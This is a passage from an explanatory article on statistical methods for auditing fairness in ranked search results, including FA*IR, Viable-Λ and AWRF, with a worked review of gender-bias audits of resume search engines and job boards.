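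Yang and Stoyanovich also sorted 1,000 German loan applicants by loan size, loan duration and a combined score. Across gender and two age groups, rND ranged from 0.05 to 0.41 and rKL from 0.01 to 0.15. Yang and Stoyanovich give no threshold above which a ranking counts as unfair.

### A high score can be luck

rND, rKL and rRD are distances. They measure how far a list is from parity, but not whether an engine that ignored gender could easily have produced the same list. That takes a significance test, which works out how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.

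Five women and five men can fill the ten-result list in 252 gender patterns, all equally likely in a random order. One pattern puts no women in the top five and 25 put exactly one there, so a random order gives women at most one of the top five places in 26 of 252 cases, or about 10% of the time. An auditor who ran 30 such searches on an engine that ordered people at random would expect about three lists as bad as this one.

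Because rND ignores direction, it is twice as likely to raise a false alarm. A shuffled list has an rND of 0.60 or more 21% of the time, and 0.29 on average. No order of these ten people can score below 0.20, because matching the overall share of women would require two and a half women in five places. Schumacher and colleagues point out more generally that random orders can't average a perfect score on these metrics, because chance deviations in either direction move the score the same way. An auditor should therefore compare a score with the average for shuffled lists of the same length and group mix, not with zero.

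Now suppose the list has 100 results, half of them women, with ten women in the top 50. With cut-offs at 50 and 100, rND is again 0.60. But a random shuffle would put ten or fewer women in the top 50 only about once in a billion tries.

Conversely, a small rND can be statistically significant. If women are half of a list of 10,000 and 48% of its top half, rND with cut-offs at 5,000 and 10,000 is 0.04. Fewer than one in 10,000 random shuffles would produce a shortfall this large, so the gap is almost certainly real, but it may be too small to matter. An audit should report both the distance, which measures the size of the gap, and the test result, which measures the evidence for it.

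### The FA\*IR test

Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *FA\*IR*. They designed it mainly for re-ranking. Their algorithm picks the best available candidate for each place unless the test requires a member of the protected group there. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2020) later released it as free software for the search engine Elasticsearch, in *FAIRSEARCH*. An auditor can use the test without re-ranking the list.

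The test starts from a minimum proportion p for the protected group. It then imagines filling each place by a toss of a weighted coin that picks a protected person with probability p. If the top-k contains $y_k$ protected people, the chance of getting that many or fewer is

$$F(y_k; k, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{y_k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

The list passes if this chance is above a threshold α at every k, from the first place to the last. Zehlike and colleagues set α at 0.1. Unlike rND, the test fails a list only for having too few protected people, never for having too many.

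For any p and α, the condition becomes a table of minimum counts. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a list needs one woman by rank 4, two by rank 7 and three by rank 9. The ten-result list meets every minimum:

| k | Women in the top-k | Minimum | Chance of so few, coin tosses | Chance of so few, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
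| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The lowest coin-toss figure is 0.19, at rank 5, well above the threshold. A list with an rND of 0.60 therefore passes.

Testing every rank gives a fair list more chances to fail by bad luck. Ten fair coin tosses fall short of at least one minimum 12.9% of the time, not 10%, and the rate climbs as lists get longer. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the threshold at each rank until a fair list fails somewhere only 10% of the time. For p = 0.5, the threshold at each rank drops to 0.031 for a list of 40, 0.021 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. The correction is milder than it would be for separate tests because the top six contains the top five, and so on down the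 list. Lowering the threshold makes the test easier to pass, so the ten-result list still passes.

Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020) acknowledged in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* that the original correction did not work for very short lists with a low p. Minimum counts are whole numbers, so only certain tables are possible, and often none of them gives a failure rate of exactly 10%. Their revised method calculates each table's failure rate exactly and searches for the table whose rate is closest to the target. *Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* (2022) extends the approach to several groups.

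### Coin tosses or shuffling?

Coin flips are independent, but in a list of real people each man near the top leaves fewer men for the places below. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the coin with a random shuffle of the people on the list, which gives the last column of the table. Shuffled lists stay closer to the overall proportions than coin flips do, so the same shortfall is stronger evidence of unfairness.

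Under this version, the ten-result list fails before correction for repeated tests, because the chance at rank 7 is 0.08, below 0.1. To correct for the repeated tests, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues simulate many shuffles and count how often one does at least as badly at its own worst rank. With ten people, we can count exactly. A shuffle does that badly if the first three places all go to men or the last three all go to women, which happens in 36 of the 252 patterns, or 14.3%. That is above 10%, so the list passes after correction.

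If only ten people matched the search, shuffling is the better model. If the ten are the first page of thousands, the coin-toss model is fine, because removing a few people barely changes the mix of those who remain. According to Cartier van Dissel and colleagues, the models start to diverge when the list contains about a tenth of the pool. They also recommend shuffling when the protected group is small or when low ranks matter. In one group of university students ranked by grades, every woman appeared in roughly the top 70%, which left only men below. The shuffling test, run in both directions, flagged this as unfair to the men, but the coin-toss test did not.

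### What a pass is worth

Neither version provides a way to choose p. In January 2017, Zehlike and colleagues collected results from XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for "economist" returned one woman in the top ten, at rank 1, although women were 27% of the top 40. Before correction, that list fails with p = 0.4, which requires a second woman by rank 9, but passes with p = 0.3, which is much closer to women's share of the top 40. Zehlike and colleagues expect p to come from a law or a voluntary commitment, such as the US goal that people with disabilities make up 12% of the workers in federal agencies. Where no such rule exists, the choice of p is disputed, as it is for any other baseline.

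The XING example also looks weaker as evidence of bias on closer inspection. If 11 women and 29 men are ranked at random, the top ten includes at most one woman 15% of the time. Zehlike and colleagues had collected results for 54 searches and picked three in which the top ten clearly differed from the top 40. That was reasonable for illustrating a method, but chance alone would produce a gap like this in several of the 54 searches.

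A pass is also weak evidence of fairness, at least for a short list. Yang and Stoyanovich's generator made M M F M M F M F F F with f set to 0.3, which favours men, but the list passed the test. With five men and five women, a list falls short of the minimum counts only if the first four places all go to men. That happens 24% of the time at f = 0.3, so the test would miss this bias about three times in four. Longer lists make the bias easier to detect. With 40 results from a large pool, the check at rank 40 alone would catch it about 70% of the time, even with the corrected threshold.

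## Gender and rank in three resume search engines

A test such as FA\*IR can show that a shortage of women near the top of a list would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the only information it uses about candidates is their group, so it can't distinguish bias in the engine from a real difference in qualifications. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, where recruiters search resumes that job seekers have posted. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and recorded about 855,000 candidates.

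The researchers used each candidate's first name to estimate the probability that the candidate was a man. When they needed two groups, they counted anyone above 0.8 as a man and anyone below 0.2 as a woman. Sapiezynski and colleagues, who reused the data from one of the sites, report that 8% of candidates fell in between. If wrong guesses are random, they usually make a real gender gap look smaller than it is.

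An engine discriminates directly if it uses gender as an input. It discriminates indirectly if it follows a rule that doesn't use gender but still puts one gender at a disadvantage. For example, an engine that favored unbroken employment would rank many mothers lower without any data on gender or parenthood. US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

Chen and colleagues used planted resumes to test for direct discrimination. They looked for indirect discrimination in the real lists by checking whether men and women with similar profiles got similar ranks, and whether men as a group ranked higher than women.

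### Do similar men and women rank alike?

For this question, they fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each feature of a profile contributes to its rank when the other features stay the same:

$$\log_2(\text{rank}) = \beta_0 + \beta_g\, m + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the probability that the candidate is a man, and each $x_j$ is a visible feature on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also includes $u$, which accounts for differences between searches for different job titles and cities, and an error term, $\varepsilon$. On all three sites, the features included education, experience, how recently the candidate had updated the resume, and how many of the search terms appeared in the current job title. The model had 12 features for Monster, 11 for Indeed, and five for CareerBuilder.

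Because the model uses the logarithm of rank, it treats the step from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the step from rank 50 to rank 100. Rank 1 is the best place, so a negative $\beta_g$ means that men rank higher than women with the same visible features. To turn the coefficient into places, multiply the rank by $2^{\beta_g}$. The largest estimate, −0.071, gives

$$2^{-0.071} \approx 0.952$$

A man's rank number is therefore about 5% smaller than a similar woman's. If she is at rank 30, he is about 1.4 places higher. At rank 10, the difference is about half a place.

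The paper's supplement gives the coefficient for 12 versions of the model, which cover each site's top 1,000 and top 100, both with all candidates and with a matched subset described below. Each percentage is how much smaller a man's rank number is than a woman's.

| Site | Depth | All candidates | Matched candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | Top 1,000 | −0.019 (1.3%) | −0.012 (0.8%) |
| Indeed | Top 100 | −0.042 (2.9%) | −0.051 (3.5%) |
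| Monster | Top 1,000 | −0.043 (2.9%) | −0.025 (1.7%) |
| Monster | Top 100 | −0.028 (1.9%) | −0.051 (3.5%) |
| CareerBuilder | Top 1,000 | −0.039 (2.7%) | −0.020 (1.4%) |
| CareerBuilder | Top 100 | −0.071 (4.8%) | −0.055 (3.7%) |

All 12 coefficients favour men, and all except the one for the matched top 1,000 on CareerBuilder are statistically significant at the 5% level. They are weaker evidence than 12 separate studies would be, because the top 100 belong to the top 1,000 and the matched candidates come from the full set. The agreement between three separate sites is more persuasive. The samples are also very large, with up to 521,783 candidates, so even a gap of around 1% can be statistically significant.

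The other coefficients help show how large the gender gap is. In the CareerBuilder model with the −0.071, a job title that matches all the search terms instead of none would move someone from rank 30 to about rank 13. Going from the least to the most experienced candidate on the list would move them only to about rank 26. The gap between a man and a similar woman is much smaller than the effect of a matching job title, but more than a third of the effect of experience.

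### Comparing matched men and women

The regression assumes that each feature has a linear effect on the logarithm of rank. If experience has a different effect, for example if only the first five years improve a candidate's rank, the regression could attribute to gender a difference that experience explains. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on men and women who closely resembled each other.

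Matching men and women on exactly the same features would have left less than 1% of the candidates, so the researchers used coarsened exact matching, which sorts each feature into bins and matches people who fall into the same bins. To match, a man and a woman had to come from searches for the same job title in the same city and have the same level of education. Their experience only had to be in the same range, so a woman with six years could match a man with seven, because both fell in the five-to-eight-year bin. The researchers also binned resume age, with ranges such as 7 to 30 days. They then reran the regression on the matched candidates, who were between about a third and a half of those in the top 1,000 whose gender was clear.

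Matching roughly halved the gap in the top 1,000 on Monster and CareerBuilder and cut it by about a third on Indeed. In the top 100, it widened the gap on Monster and Indeed and narrowed it on CareerBuilder. The three matched estimates for the top 100 are almost the same (−0.051, −0.051 and −0.055), so the straight-line assumption is less likely to have produced the result.

The matched candidates were not typical, though. On Indeed, the average score for a matching job title fell from about 0.29 to 0.21, because people with unusual combinations of features are harder to match. The matched results are therefore less informative about the candidates who fit a search best, whom recruiters most want to see.

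The direction of the gap can also depend on the scale. Among matched candidates in Indeed's top 1,000, women ranked slightly ahead on average, at 481 compared with 484 for men. In the regression for the same people, men were slightly ahead, probably because the logarithm gives more weight to places near the top, where men did better. Among matched candidates in Indeed's top 100, the average rank was 49.3 for men and 50.6 for women. The logarithm is a reasonable choice because recruiters look at the top more, but these results don't show that men rank higher throughout Indeed's lists.

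Chen and colleagues also checked how well the matched models reproduced the engines' real rankings. They sorted candidates by predicted rank and scored the result with nDCG, the measure of search quality that rND borrows from. Most searches scored above 0.9, which they call "extremely strong". How strong a score of 0.9 is depends on how they defined relevance. If relevance fell in equal steps from the first real result to the last, a random order of 1,000 people would score about 0.90.

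### Do men as a group rank higher?

The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test to compare the groups as wholes, according to *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines* (Balajiee, 2020), a student's notes on a talk by Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the paper.

The test compares every man on a list with every woman and counts how often the man ranks higher. The ten-result list M M F M M F M F F F has 25 such pairs. Two men rank above the first woman, four above the second, and all five above each of the others:

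$$U = 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21$$

A random order would give 12.5 on average. Of the 252 possible patterns, 12 favour men at least this strongly and 12 favour women at least this strongly, so chance would produce a gap at least this large 9.5% of the time. An auditor using the usual 5% threshold would not call this list unfair.

With 700 searches per site, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce about 35 false alarms. According to Balajiee's notes, the researchers corrected for this and still found men ranked consistently higher. Chen's (2017) dissertation, *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces*, includes this audit and reports significant inequality on all three sites, "almost always to the detriment of female candidates".

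The U test does not account for searchers paying more attention to higher ranks. It treats a man at rank 901 and a woman at rank 902 the same as a man at rank 1 and a woman at rank 2. It also does not account for qualifications. In CareerBuilder's top 1,000, the average rank was 210 for men and 248 for women, a gap of 38 places, but the gap was less than one place among candidates matched on qualifications. On Monster, matching reduced the gap from 25 places to five.

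These averages combine searches for different jobs, so part of the original gap may come from men appearing more often in short lists, where nobody can rank very low. The two kinds of unfairness still need separate tests, because a recruiter on CareerBuilder could have seen women ranked well below men overall, even though women ranked almost level with men who had similar profiles.

### Do the engines use gender itself?

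The planted resumes, which differed only in gender, appeared next to each other in the results, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the sites did not use inferred gender as an explicit input.

That is good evidence against a large penalty for women but weaker evidence against a small one, because even the largest gap in the regressions would separate two people near rank 30 by only one or two places. To look for an effect that small, an auditor would have to check whether the man's resume came first more often than the woman's across many pairs.

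A larger experiment in China did find direct use of gender. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2025) studied the country's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. It audited the jobs each board recommended to job seekers, so its results do not show how the boards rank people for recruiters.

On each board, Zhang and Kuhn chose 35 combinations of industry and occupation and created pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair listed the same desired work and city, and differed only in declared gender and a matching name. The researchers first recorded the recommendations before using either profile to view or apply for jobs. They then used the profiles to apply for the top ten recommended jobs in several rounds over the following weeks to see how the recommendations changed.

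Of the ads the boards showed to the men and women, 87.6% were the same. The differences in the rest were small but clear:

- Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience.
- Women saw more ads with stereotypically female wording, by 0.07 standard deviations. These ads were more likely to ask for patience or care, or to list requirements about the applicant's face or figure.
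- Ads shown only to men more often mentioned leadership and working under pressure.

These gaps already appeared in the first set of recommendations, before anyone had applied for a job or any recruiter had reacted to the profiles. The boards must therefore have used the declared gender or the name. Zhang and Kuhn think the declared gender is much more likely, since the boards have it on file and Chinese rules don't explicitly prohibit using it in matching.

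Zhang and Kuhn used matched profiles, so they needed no statistical controls. Chen and colleagues ran regressions on real candidates and could control only for the qualifications they could see.

### Why might a gap remain?

On the American sites, men ranked slightly above women with the same visible features. If the sites did not use gender, they may have rewarded qualifications or other details that the regression left out. The paired resumes would not reveal this, because the planted resumes for the man and the woman shared those details too.

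A small difference between men and women on a feature missing from the regression could produce the whole estimated gender gap of −0.071. If that feature affected rank as strongly as a matching job title did on CareerBuilder, and was unrelated to the features already in the model, men would need to score only 0.06 higher than women on its scale from 0 to 1. Average education scores differed by that much in CareerBuilder's top 1,000, at 0.46 for men and 0.40 for women. If women were instead better qualified in ways the researchers couldn't measure, the regression would understate the gap.

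Resume wording is a plausible explanation for the gender gap. Monster tells recruiters that the resumes at the top are those that repeat their search terms the most. Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the search terms appeared in a job title or a list of skills, not how often a resume repeated them, so two people with the same score could have had different ranks. A gender gap would follow if men repeated the relevant terms more, but neither Monster's advice nor the audit shows that they did.

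The researchers' scores could also miss a match that the engine recognised. According to *Power Resume Search*, a 2016 product description from Monster, a search for "RN" finds nurses. In the audit, someone with the job title "nurse" would have scored zero for that search. If women and men tend to use different titles for the same work, such errors could create a false gender gap or hide a real one.

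There is some evidence against hidden qualifications as an explanation for the gap. Balajiee's notes suggest that Wilson's team checked whether the engines extracted further details from resumes, such as the candidate's university, and found no significant effect. The matched gaps in the top 100 were also about the same on all three sites, although the model for CareerBuilder had fewer than half as many features as the other two. If the visible features had explained much of the gap, the site with the fewest controls might have shown a larger one. But the sites have different users and engines, so this is only weak evidence.

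Another possible explanation is that an engine was trained on the choices of recruiters who chose men more often, and so favours resumes like the ones they chose. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex had hidden names and photographs from its recruiters in 2021, and in 2023 it introduced software that recommends candidates for each vacancy. The software recommended women at 64% of the rate at which it recommended men. Kaya and Bogers suspect that it learned this from choices recruiters made before names and photographs were hidden.

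They didn't test that suspicion, and their data suggest another explanation. When recruiters used an ordinary keyword search instead of the software, the women in the database still appeared in front of them at only 69% of the men's rate. That search had no learned ranking and showed no names. At least part of the gap could therefore come from the kinds of jobs employers advertised, or from how well men's and women's resumes matched the keywords.

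In China, Zhang and Kuhn found hints that recruiters' reactions increased the amount of stereotypically female wording in the ads women saw, but this contributed little to the overall gaps. There is no direct evidence that the Indeed, Monster or CareerBuilder engines learned from recruiters. Monster's 2016 description of its engine covers only how relevant and recent a candidate's qualifications are. Unmeasured differences in resumes are the better-supported explanation, mostly because small differences would be enough.

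### Does so small a gap matter?

Dropping from rank 28 to rank 30 usually makes no difference to one woman in one search. It has no effect if the recruiter reads 50 profiles or stops after ten. It matters when the recruiter stops between the two ranks, for example because the first page ends there.

Suppose a site has equal numbers of men and women with the same features, spread evenly down its lists, and the men's rank numbers are 4.8% smaller. Over many searches, recruiters will have seen about 95 women for every 100 men, wherever they stop reading. With the smallest estimate, 0.8%, they will have seen about 99. The actual effect also depends on how quickly recruiters lose interest as they read. Sapiezynski and colleagues explored this by reanalysing one site's lists under different attention models.

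As Kaya and Bogers explain, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines is that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. A ratio of 95% is well above that threshold, but it compares only men and women with the same visible features. The rule applies to the total gap, which also includes any gap that comes from differences in those features.

The effect on women's careers also depends on how much hiring begins with a search. On one of the Chinese boards in 2018, according to Zhang and Kuhn, 82.4% of the resumes that employers downloaded came from people who had applied for a job. A small disadvantage in resume search would have affected only the other 17.6%. The share of resumes found through search may be different in the US, and it is probably higher in fields where recruiters seek out most candidates.

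The data for Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder are also more than nine years old, since Chen's dissertation already contained the audit in May 2017. The sites may have changed how they rank people since then. An engine that judges relevance with a language model, as LinkedIn's general people search now does, is less likely to rank a resume higher for repeating the search terms, but other differences in how men and women describe their work could affect its rankings.

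## The Viable-Λ test and models of user attention

How much a low rank harms someone depends on how far down the list users read, which an outside auditor rarely knows. The rND family models attention with a fixed logarithmic discount. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead searched for any plausible pattern of attention that would make a list fair. If no such pattern exists, the list fails their Viable-Λ test (Λ stands for the attention model's settings). If one exists, the auditor can compare it with what is known about the site's users.

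### The five inputs

The auditor has to supply five things:

1. Group probabilities. Each result gets a probability of belonging to each group, so a candidate whose name suggests a 70% chance of being a woman counts as 0.7 of a woman. A score on a continuous scale, such as political lean, also works.
2. Attention weights. Each rank gets a share of users' attention, and the shares add up to 1.
3. A population estimate, which is the baseline.
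4. A distance between the group's exposure and the baseline.
5. A threshold, the largest distance that still counts as fair.

Women's exposure is still a sum of attention weights $w_j$, but each result now counts by its probability $a_j$ of being a woman:

$$E = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, a_j$$

For two groups, Sapiezynski and colleagues measure the distance from the baseline $b$ in standard errors:

$$z = \frac{E - b}{\sqrt{b(1-b)/n}}$$

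The standard error in the denominator is how much the share of women typically varies by chance among $n$ people drawn from a large pool. The list fails if $z$ is beyond the threshold for every plausible setting of the attention weights.

### Choosing the attention curve

Sapiezynski and colleagues reject the logarithmic discount partly because it falls too slowly. In a list of 1,000 results, the first gets only about ten times the weight of the last, so the last ten together count about as much as the first. They also object that the discount can't be adjusted for different kinds of search, even though someone looking for a film trailer probably reads fewer results than someone hiring an engineer.

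They use a truncated geometric distribution instead:

$$w_j = \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)^{j-1}}{1-(1-\lambda)^n}$$

The geometric attention model describes a user who reads from the top and, after each result, stops with probability λ. The larger λ is, the more steeply attention falls down the ranking. On a long list, such a user reads about 1/λ results on average.

A small experiment can narrow the range of λ. In the paper's example, 16 test users view 27 results on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 21 to 33 results, which puts λ between 0.030 and 0.048. (The paper misprints the upper limit as 0.47, which would let in much steeper curves.)

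The case against the logarithmic discount is strong for long lists but weaker for a single page of web results. Allawati and colleagues found that viewing times at ranks 2, 3 and 4 were 70%, 55% and 48% of the time at rank 1. The logarithmic discount gives 63%, 50% and 43%. A geometric curve that matches rank 2 gives 49% and 34% at the next two ranks and keeps falling, whereas the measured times levelled off. Clicks drop faster than viewing times, so the geometric curve may fit them better.

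A curve with one parameter can't capture every pattern in user attention. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that the last result on a page gets more clicks than the one above it, and that attention drops sharply at each page break. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) describes several models of attention, including the cascade model, in which users are more likely to stop after a relevant result. A person's exposure then also depends on how relevant the people ranked above them are. If everyone is equally relevant, the cascade model reduces to the geometric curve.

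### The ten-result list under different curves

In the list M M F M M F M F F F, women hold ranks 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. With a baseline of 0.5, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/10}$ = 0.158.

| Attention model | Attention to rank 1 | Women's exposure | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every rank | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Geometric, λ = 0.1 | 15% | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic, 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 22% | 0.39 | 0.7 |
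| Geometric, λ = 0.5 | 50% | 0.15 | 2.2 |

With a threshold of one standard error, the list is fair at λ = 0.1 and unfair at λ = 0.5. The verdict changes at about λ = 0.19, where the model's users read an average of 4.7 of the ten profiles. An auditor who knows only that recruiters read between two and eight profiles has to pass the list, but can fail it after learning that they read two.

However, the figure of 2.2 standard errors overstates the evidence. The standard error formula weights all ten people equally, but at λ = 0.5 one person gets half the attention, so exposure varies much more by chance. Of the 252 possible gender patterns, 23 give women 0.15 or less of the exposure, so a random order would produce a share this low 9% of the time. And 64% of random orders would be more than one standard error from parity, about twice the 32% that the threshold implies. When attention falls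 steeply down the ranking, comparison with shuffled lists is more reliable than the formula, as it is for rND.

### Resume search

The first of three demonstrations uses the gender estimates that Chen and colleagues made for one resume site. Sapiezynski and colleagues kept the 412 lists with at least 100 candidates and used each list's gender mix as its baseline.

About 92% of the lists could be fair at a threshold of one standard error, and all of them could be at two. At one standard error, more lists were unfair to women than to men. The shares were 6% and 3% of all lists in the paper's text, but 5% and 3% in its figure. The researchers also tried nine fixed attention curves, for recruiters who view between 10% and 50% of the list on average. Under every curve, more lists under-represented women than men.

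These pass rates are close to what an engine that ignored gender would get. For a list of 100, viewing half the results corresponds to λ = 0.02 by the paper's approximation. At that setting, a randomly shuffled list would be more than one standard error from parity about 8% of the time, and more than two standard errors away less than once in 2,000 lists. The tilt against women is more informative. Roughly 20 to 25 lists tilted against women, compared with 12 against men. This difference could still be luck, but it agrees with the small advantage for men that Chen and colleagues found by regression.

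### A dating service

For the second demonstration, the researchers used their 672 lists from a dating service. They used software to infer race from the photographs and compared Black profiles with all others.

The choice of baseline mattered because Black people made up 13% of the 4,407 different profiles but 16% of an average list. Measured against the 13%, the lists over-represented Black profiles whatever the attention curve. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the service may have been compensating for lower click rates on Black profiles. They then switched the baseline to the mix that the service displayed, to see whether the order within each list was fair.

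With this second baseline, most lists were within the threshold under every curve, but the direction of bias among the rest depended on the curve. When attention fell steeply with rank, more lists were unfair to Black users than to others. When users viewed 30% to 45% of the list on average, more lists favoured Black users. This happened because white profiles took first place in 54% of lists but made up 48% of the profiles displayed, while Black profiles were over-represented at the other high ranks.

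Swapping the first and third results in the ten-result list produces the same reversal. The list becomes F M M M M F M F F F, and women's exposure is 0.52 at λ = 0.5, slightly above parity, but 0.44 at λ = 0.1.

Sapiezynski and colleagues also averaged several lists and tested the average. The more lists they combined, the more of the averages were fair, and steeper attention curves required more lists. Averaging cancels out random reshuffling but not a persistent bias, such as profiles of one race appearing first too often. An engine that ordered profiles at random would therefore eventually pass under any curve.

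### Partisan lean in web search

The third demonstration has no protected group. It uses the first pages of Google results for political queries, with each website scored from −1 (only Democratic voters share its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republican voters do). The researchers weighted the scores by attention and compared the total with zero, but did not apply a threshold.

Results for "financial regulation" were neutral under every attention curve. For "obamacare continue", three very conservative sources made the page lean Republican overall, but it leaned liberal when attention fell steeply down the page, because three of the first four results leaned liberal. "Medicare reform" showed the opposite pattern because nearly all its sources leaned Democratic, but a strongly conservative one came first. The researchers picked these three from 1,443 queries because they best show the effect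 of attention, so they don't show how often a verdict changes with the attention curve.

Sapiezynski and colleagues do not present the three demonstrations as audits, and they say they are not claiming that any of the services is biased. In their view, nobody can settle that question without the real attention curve. They recommend the test to the companies and their internal auditors, who can measure attention.

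### How an unfair list can pass

The test gives the engine the benefit of the doubt, and some of the usual choices make it very hard to fail.

An auditor can take the baseline from the returned list. Suppose 1,000 people match a search, half of them women, but the engine shows only 100 people, 20 of them women. If those 20 are spread evenly down the list, the engine passes against a baseline of 20%. Sapiezynski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They give the example of an Amazon recruiting system that ranked women lower, where an auditor who saw only the top 100 would underestimate how many women had been available. They advise auditors to check first for missing groups and direct discrimination, for example with paired resumes, which don't detect indirect discrimination.

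Using the list's own mix as the baseline also means that the range of λ can decide whether a list passes. As λ approaches zero, the ranks approach equal weight and exposure approaches the baseline, so any list would pass if the auditor allowed flat enough curves. In the resume demonstration, each list could also pass with its own λ, although the same recruiters presumably use the site for all the searches. Requiring one λ for all the lists would be stricter and more realistic.

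The two-standard-error threshold is lenient even for long lists. Suppose a list of 100 candidates, half of them women, has 15 women in the first 50 places and 35 in the last 50, evenly mixed within each half. At λ = 0.02, women's exposure is 0.41, which is 1.9 standard errors below parity. The list therefore passes, even though a random shuffle would put 15 or fewer women in the top half only about six times in 100,000.

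Sapiezynski and colleagues assume that users read all of a short list and give every rank equal weight, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. Under this assumption, any short list passes the test if the baseline is taken from the same list, so even M M M M M F F F F F counts as perfectly fair. Later evidence contradicts the assumption. When Fabris and colleagues gave participants lists of ten job candidates, the bottom half got 26% of the picks, only slightly more than the 23% it got in lists of twenty. Merit explains part of the gap between the halves, but rank clearly mattered on the short lists too.

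### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Later researchers kept the exposure calculation but dropped the search for a plausible curve. Raj and Ekstrand named the simplified version attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). The auditor picks one attention model, computes each group's share of exposure and reports how far those shares are from a target. Raj and Ekstrand recommended it as the most generally useful metric for single rankings, because it handles several groups, uncertain group labels and different attention models.

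AWRF became an official metric of the Fair Ranking Track at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-run event where research teams compete on shared search tasks. The track started in 2019 with academic papers and later moved to Wikipedia. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which each system lists 500 articles for volunteer editors to improve. The aim is to give articles about different groups a fair chance of improvement.

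The formula is

$$\text{AWRF} = 1 - \text{JS}(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{t})$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the distribution of exposure across groups, $\mathbf{t}$ is the target, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the measure in rKL. A score of 1 means that exposure matches the target exactly.

The organisers set the target by averaging the mix of relevant articles with the distribution of the world's population for geography, and with an equal split for gender. If 20% of the relevant biographies were of women, for example, the target would be about 35%. They chose this compromise because matching the existing mix would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's gaps, while equal exposure would ignore real differences between topics.

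They also went back to a logarithmic discount. Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Fair Rankings* that the original method allowed any attention model and distance, and that TREC fixed both. Fixing them makes sense for a competition, which needs one score that everyone can reproduce, but in an audit it brings back the assumption that Sapiezynski and colleagues had tried to remove.

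Readers used to percentages can easily misjudge AWRF scores. With TREC's weights and a 50% target, the ten-result list scores 0.99, and the order with all five men first still scores 0.98. Schumacher and colleagues calculate that a list that gives no exposure to a group with a 10% target scores about 0.95. AWRF also has no sign, so it doesn't show which group gets less exposure than its target.

In the 2022 competition, AWRF scores were much lower, between 0.44 and 0.52, because the organisers combined gender, geography, occupation and six other traits into more than 11 million categories, far too many for 500 articles to represent. The final score multiplied AWRF by nDCG, which measures search quality. nDCG varied more between systems, from 0.52 to 0.72, so it affected their final order more than AWRF did. Two runs with identical scores had the highest AWRF, and one of them was labelled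 as ranking by relevance alone.

The attention model can still change which system looks fairest. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) applied AWRF to book recommendations and found that geometric and cascade models ranked the systems differently. More recently, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) used AWRF to score search systems based on language models.

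### Fairness over repeated lists

A search engine can give equally good people equal attention over a series of lists, but not within a single list. With λ = 0.5 and only two results, the first result gets two thirds of the attention. If the engine alternates the order, each person gets half over time.

Expected exposure applies this idea to groups. The auditor averages each group's exposure over many rankings for the same query, $\gamma_g$, and compares it with an ideal, $\gamma_g^*$, in which equally relevant results get equal exposure on average. The expected exposure loss is

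$$\text{EEL} = \sum_g (\gamma_g - \gamma_g^*)^2$$

In TREC's version of this task, each system produced 100 rankings of 20 articles per query. The ideal rankings put relevant articles that needed more work first, and spread exposure among articles with similar needs according to the same compromise target as before. The best system had a loss of 1.12, about half the 2.22 of a run that considered only relevance. Ekstrand and colleagues report that entrants' strategies included choosing from a pool of rankings according to how much exposure each group had received so far.

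Variation matters more than accuracy to the fairness of an engine that always returns the same list. In the master's thesis *Investigating fair rankers under the expected exposure framework*, Visser (2022) analysed such an engine on TREC's academic search data and found that better relevance predictions did little for its fairness, while re-ranking its output with fairness in mind helped most.

An outside auditor can use repeated lists to see what happens to groups over time, but average exposure doesn't show when the exposure came. A candidate who ranks first for a recruiter hiring one person and fiftieth for a recruiter hiring thirty has the same average as a candidate with those ranks swapped, although their chances of a job may be very different. The auditor also has to know which searches real users run, and how often.

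### Does equal exposure lead to equal shortlisting?

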